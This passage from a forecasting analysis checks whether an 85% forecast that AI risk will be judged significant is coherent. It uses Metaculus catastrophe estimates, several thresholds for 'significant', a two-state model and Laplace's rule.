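The lack of a threshold for "significant" is a bigger problem. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that the world's population would fall by a tenth within a five-year period before 2100. By June 2026, they gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred. Multiplying the two puts the risk from AI at about 7.5%, although the forecasts come from different dates and partly different people. Such estimates can also change a lot. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* includes an update in which the figures for AI had almost doubled.

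If the bar is 1%, today's estimate is far above it, and a loss rate of 1% a year would be reasonable. With that loss rate and a gain rate of 8%, the model gives 92%, so 85% looks slightly low. If the bar is 5%, today's estimate is only just above it. The model's 79% and the scenarios' 74.5% suggest that 85% is a little high, though well within the uncertainty of the inputs.

If the bar is 10%, Metaculus doesn't currently judge the risk significant, and the model gives a 57% probability that the risk will be judged significant by 2040. An 85% forecast would also be incoherent for a single forecaster whose present estimate is below 8.5%, because that is the lowest estimate consistent with an 85% chance of later giving at least 10%.

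A forecaster who considers the three bars equally likely should average 92%, about 75% and 57%, and enter about 75%. This is about ten points below the 85%, but inside the 65% to 90% range shown beside it.

The 85% is hardest to defend if the judgement must hold without a break. The two-state model puts the chance of that at 67%. If Metaculus forecasters have held the judgement for the eight years since 2018, Laplace's rule puts the chance of 13 more years without a lapse at 9/22, or 41%. The rule is too pessimistic here because it assumes an even chance of a lapse in the first year. If that chance is 3% instead, the figure rises to about 76%, which is still nine points below 85%.
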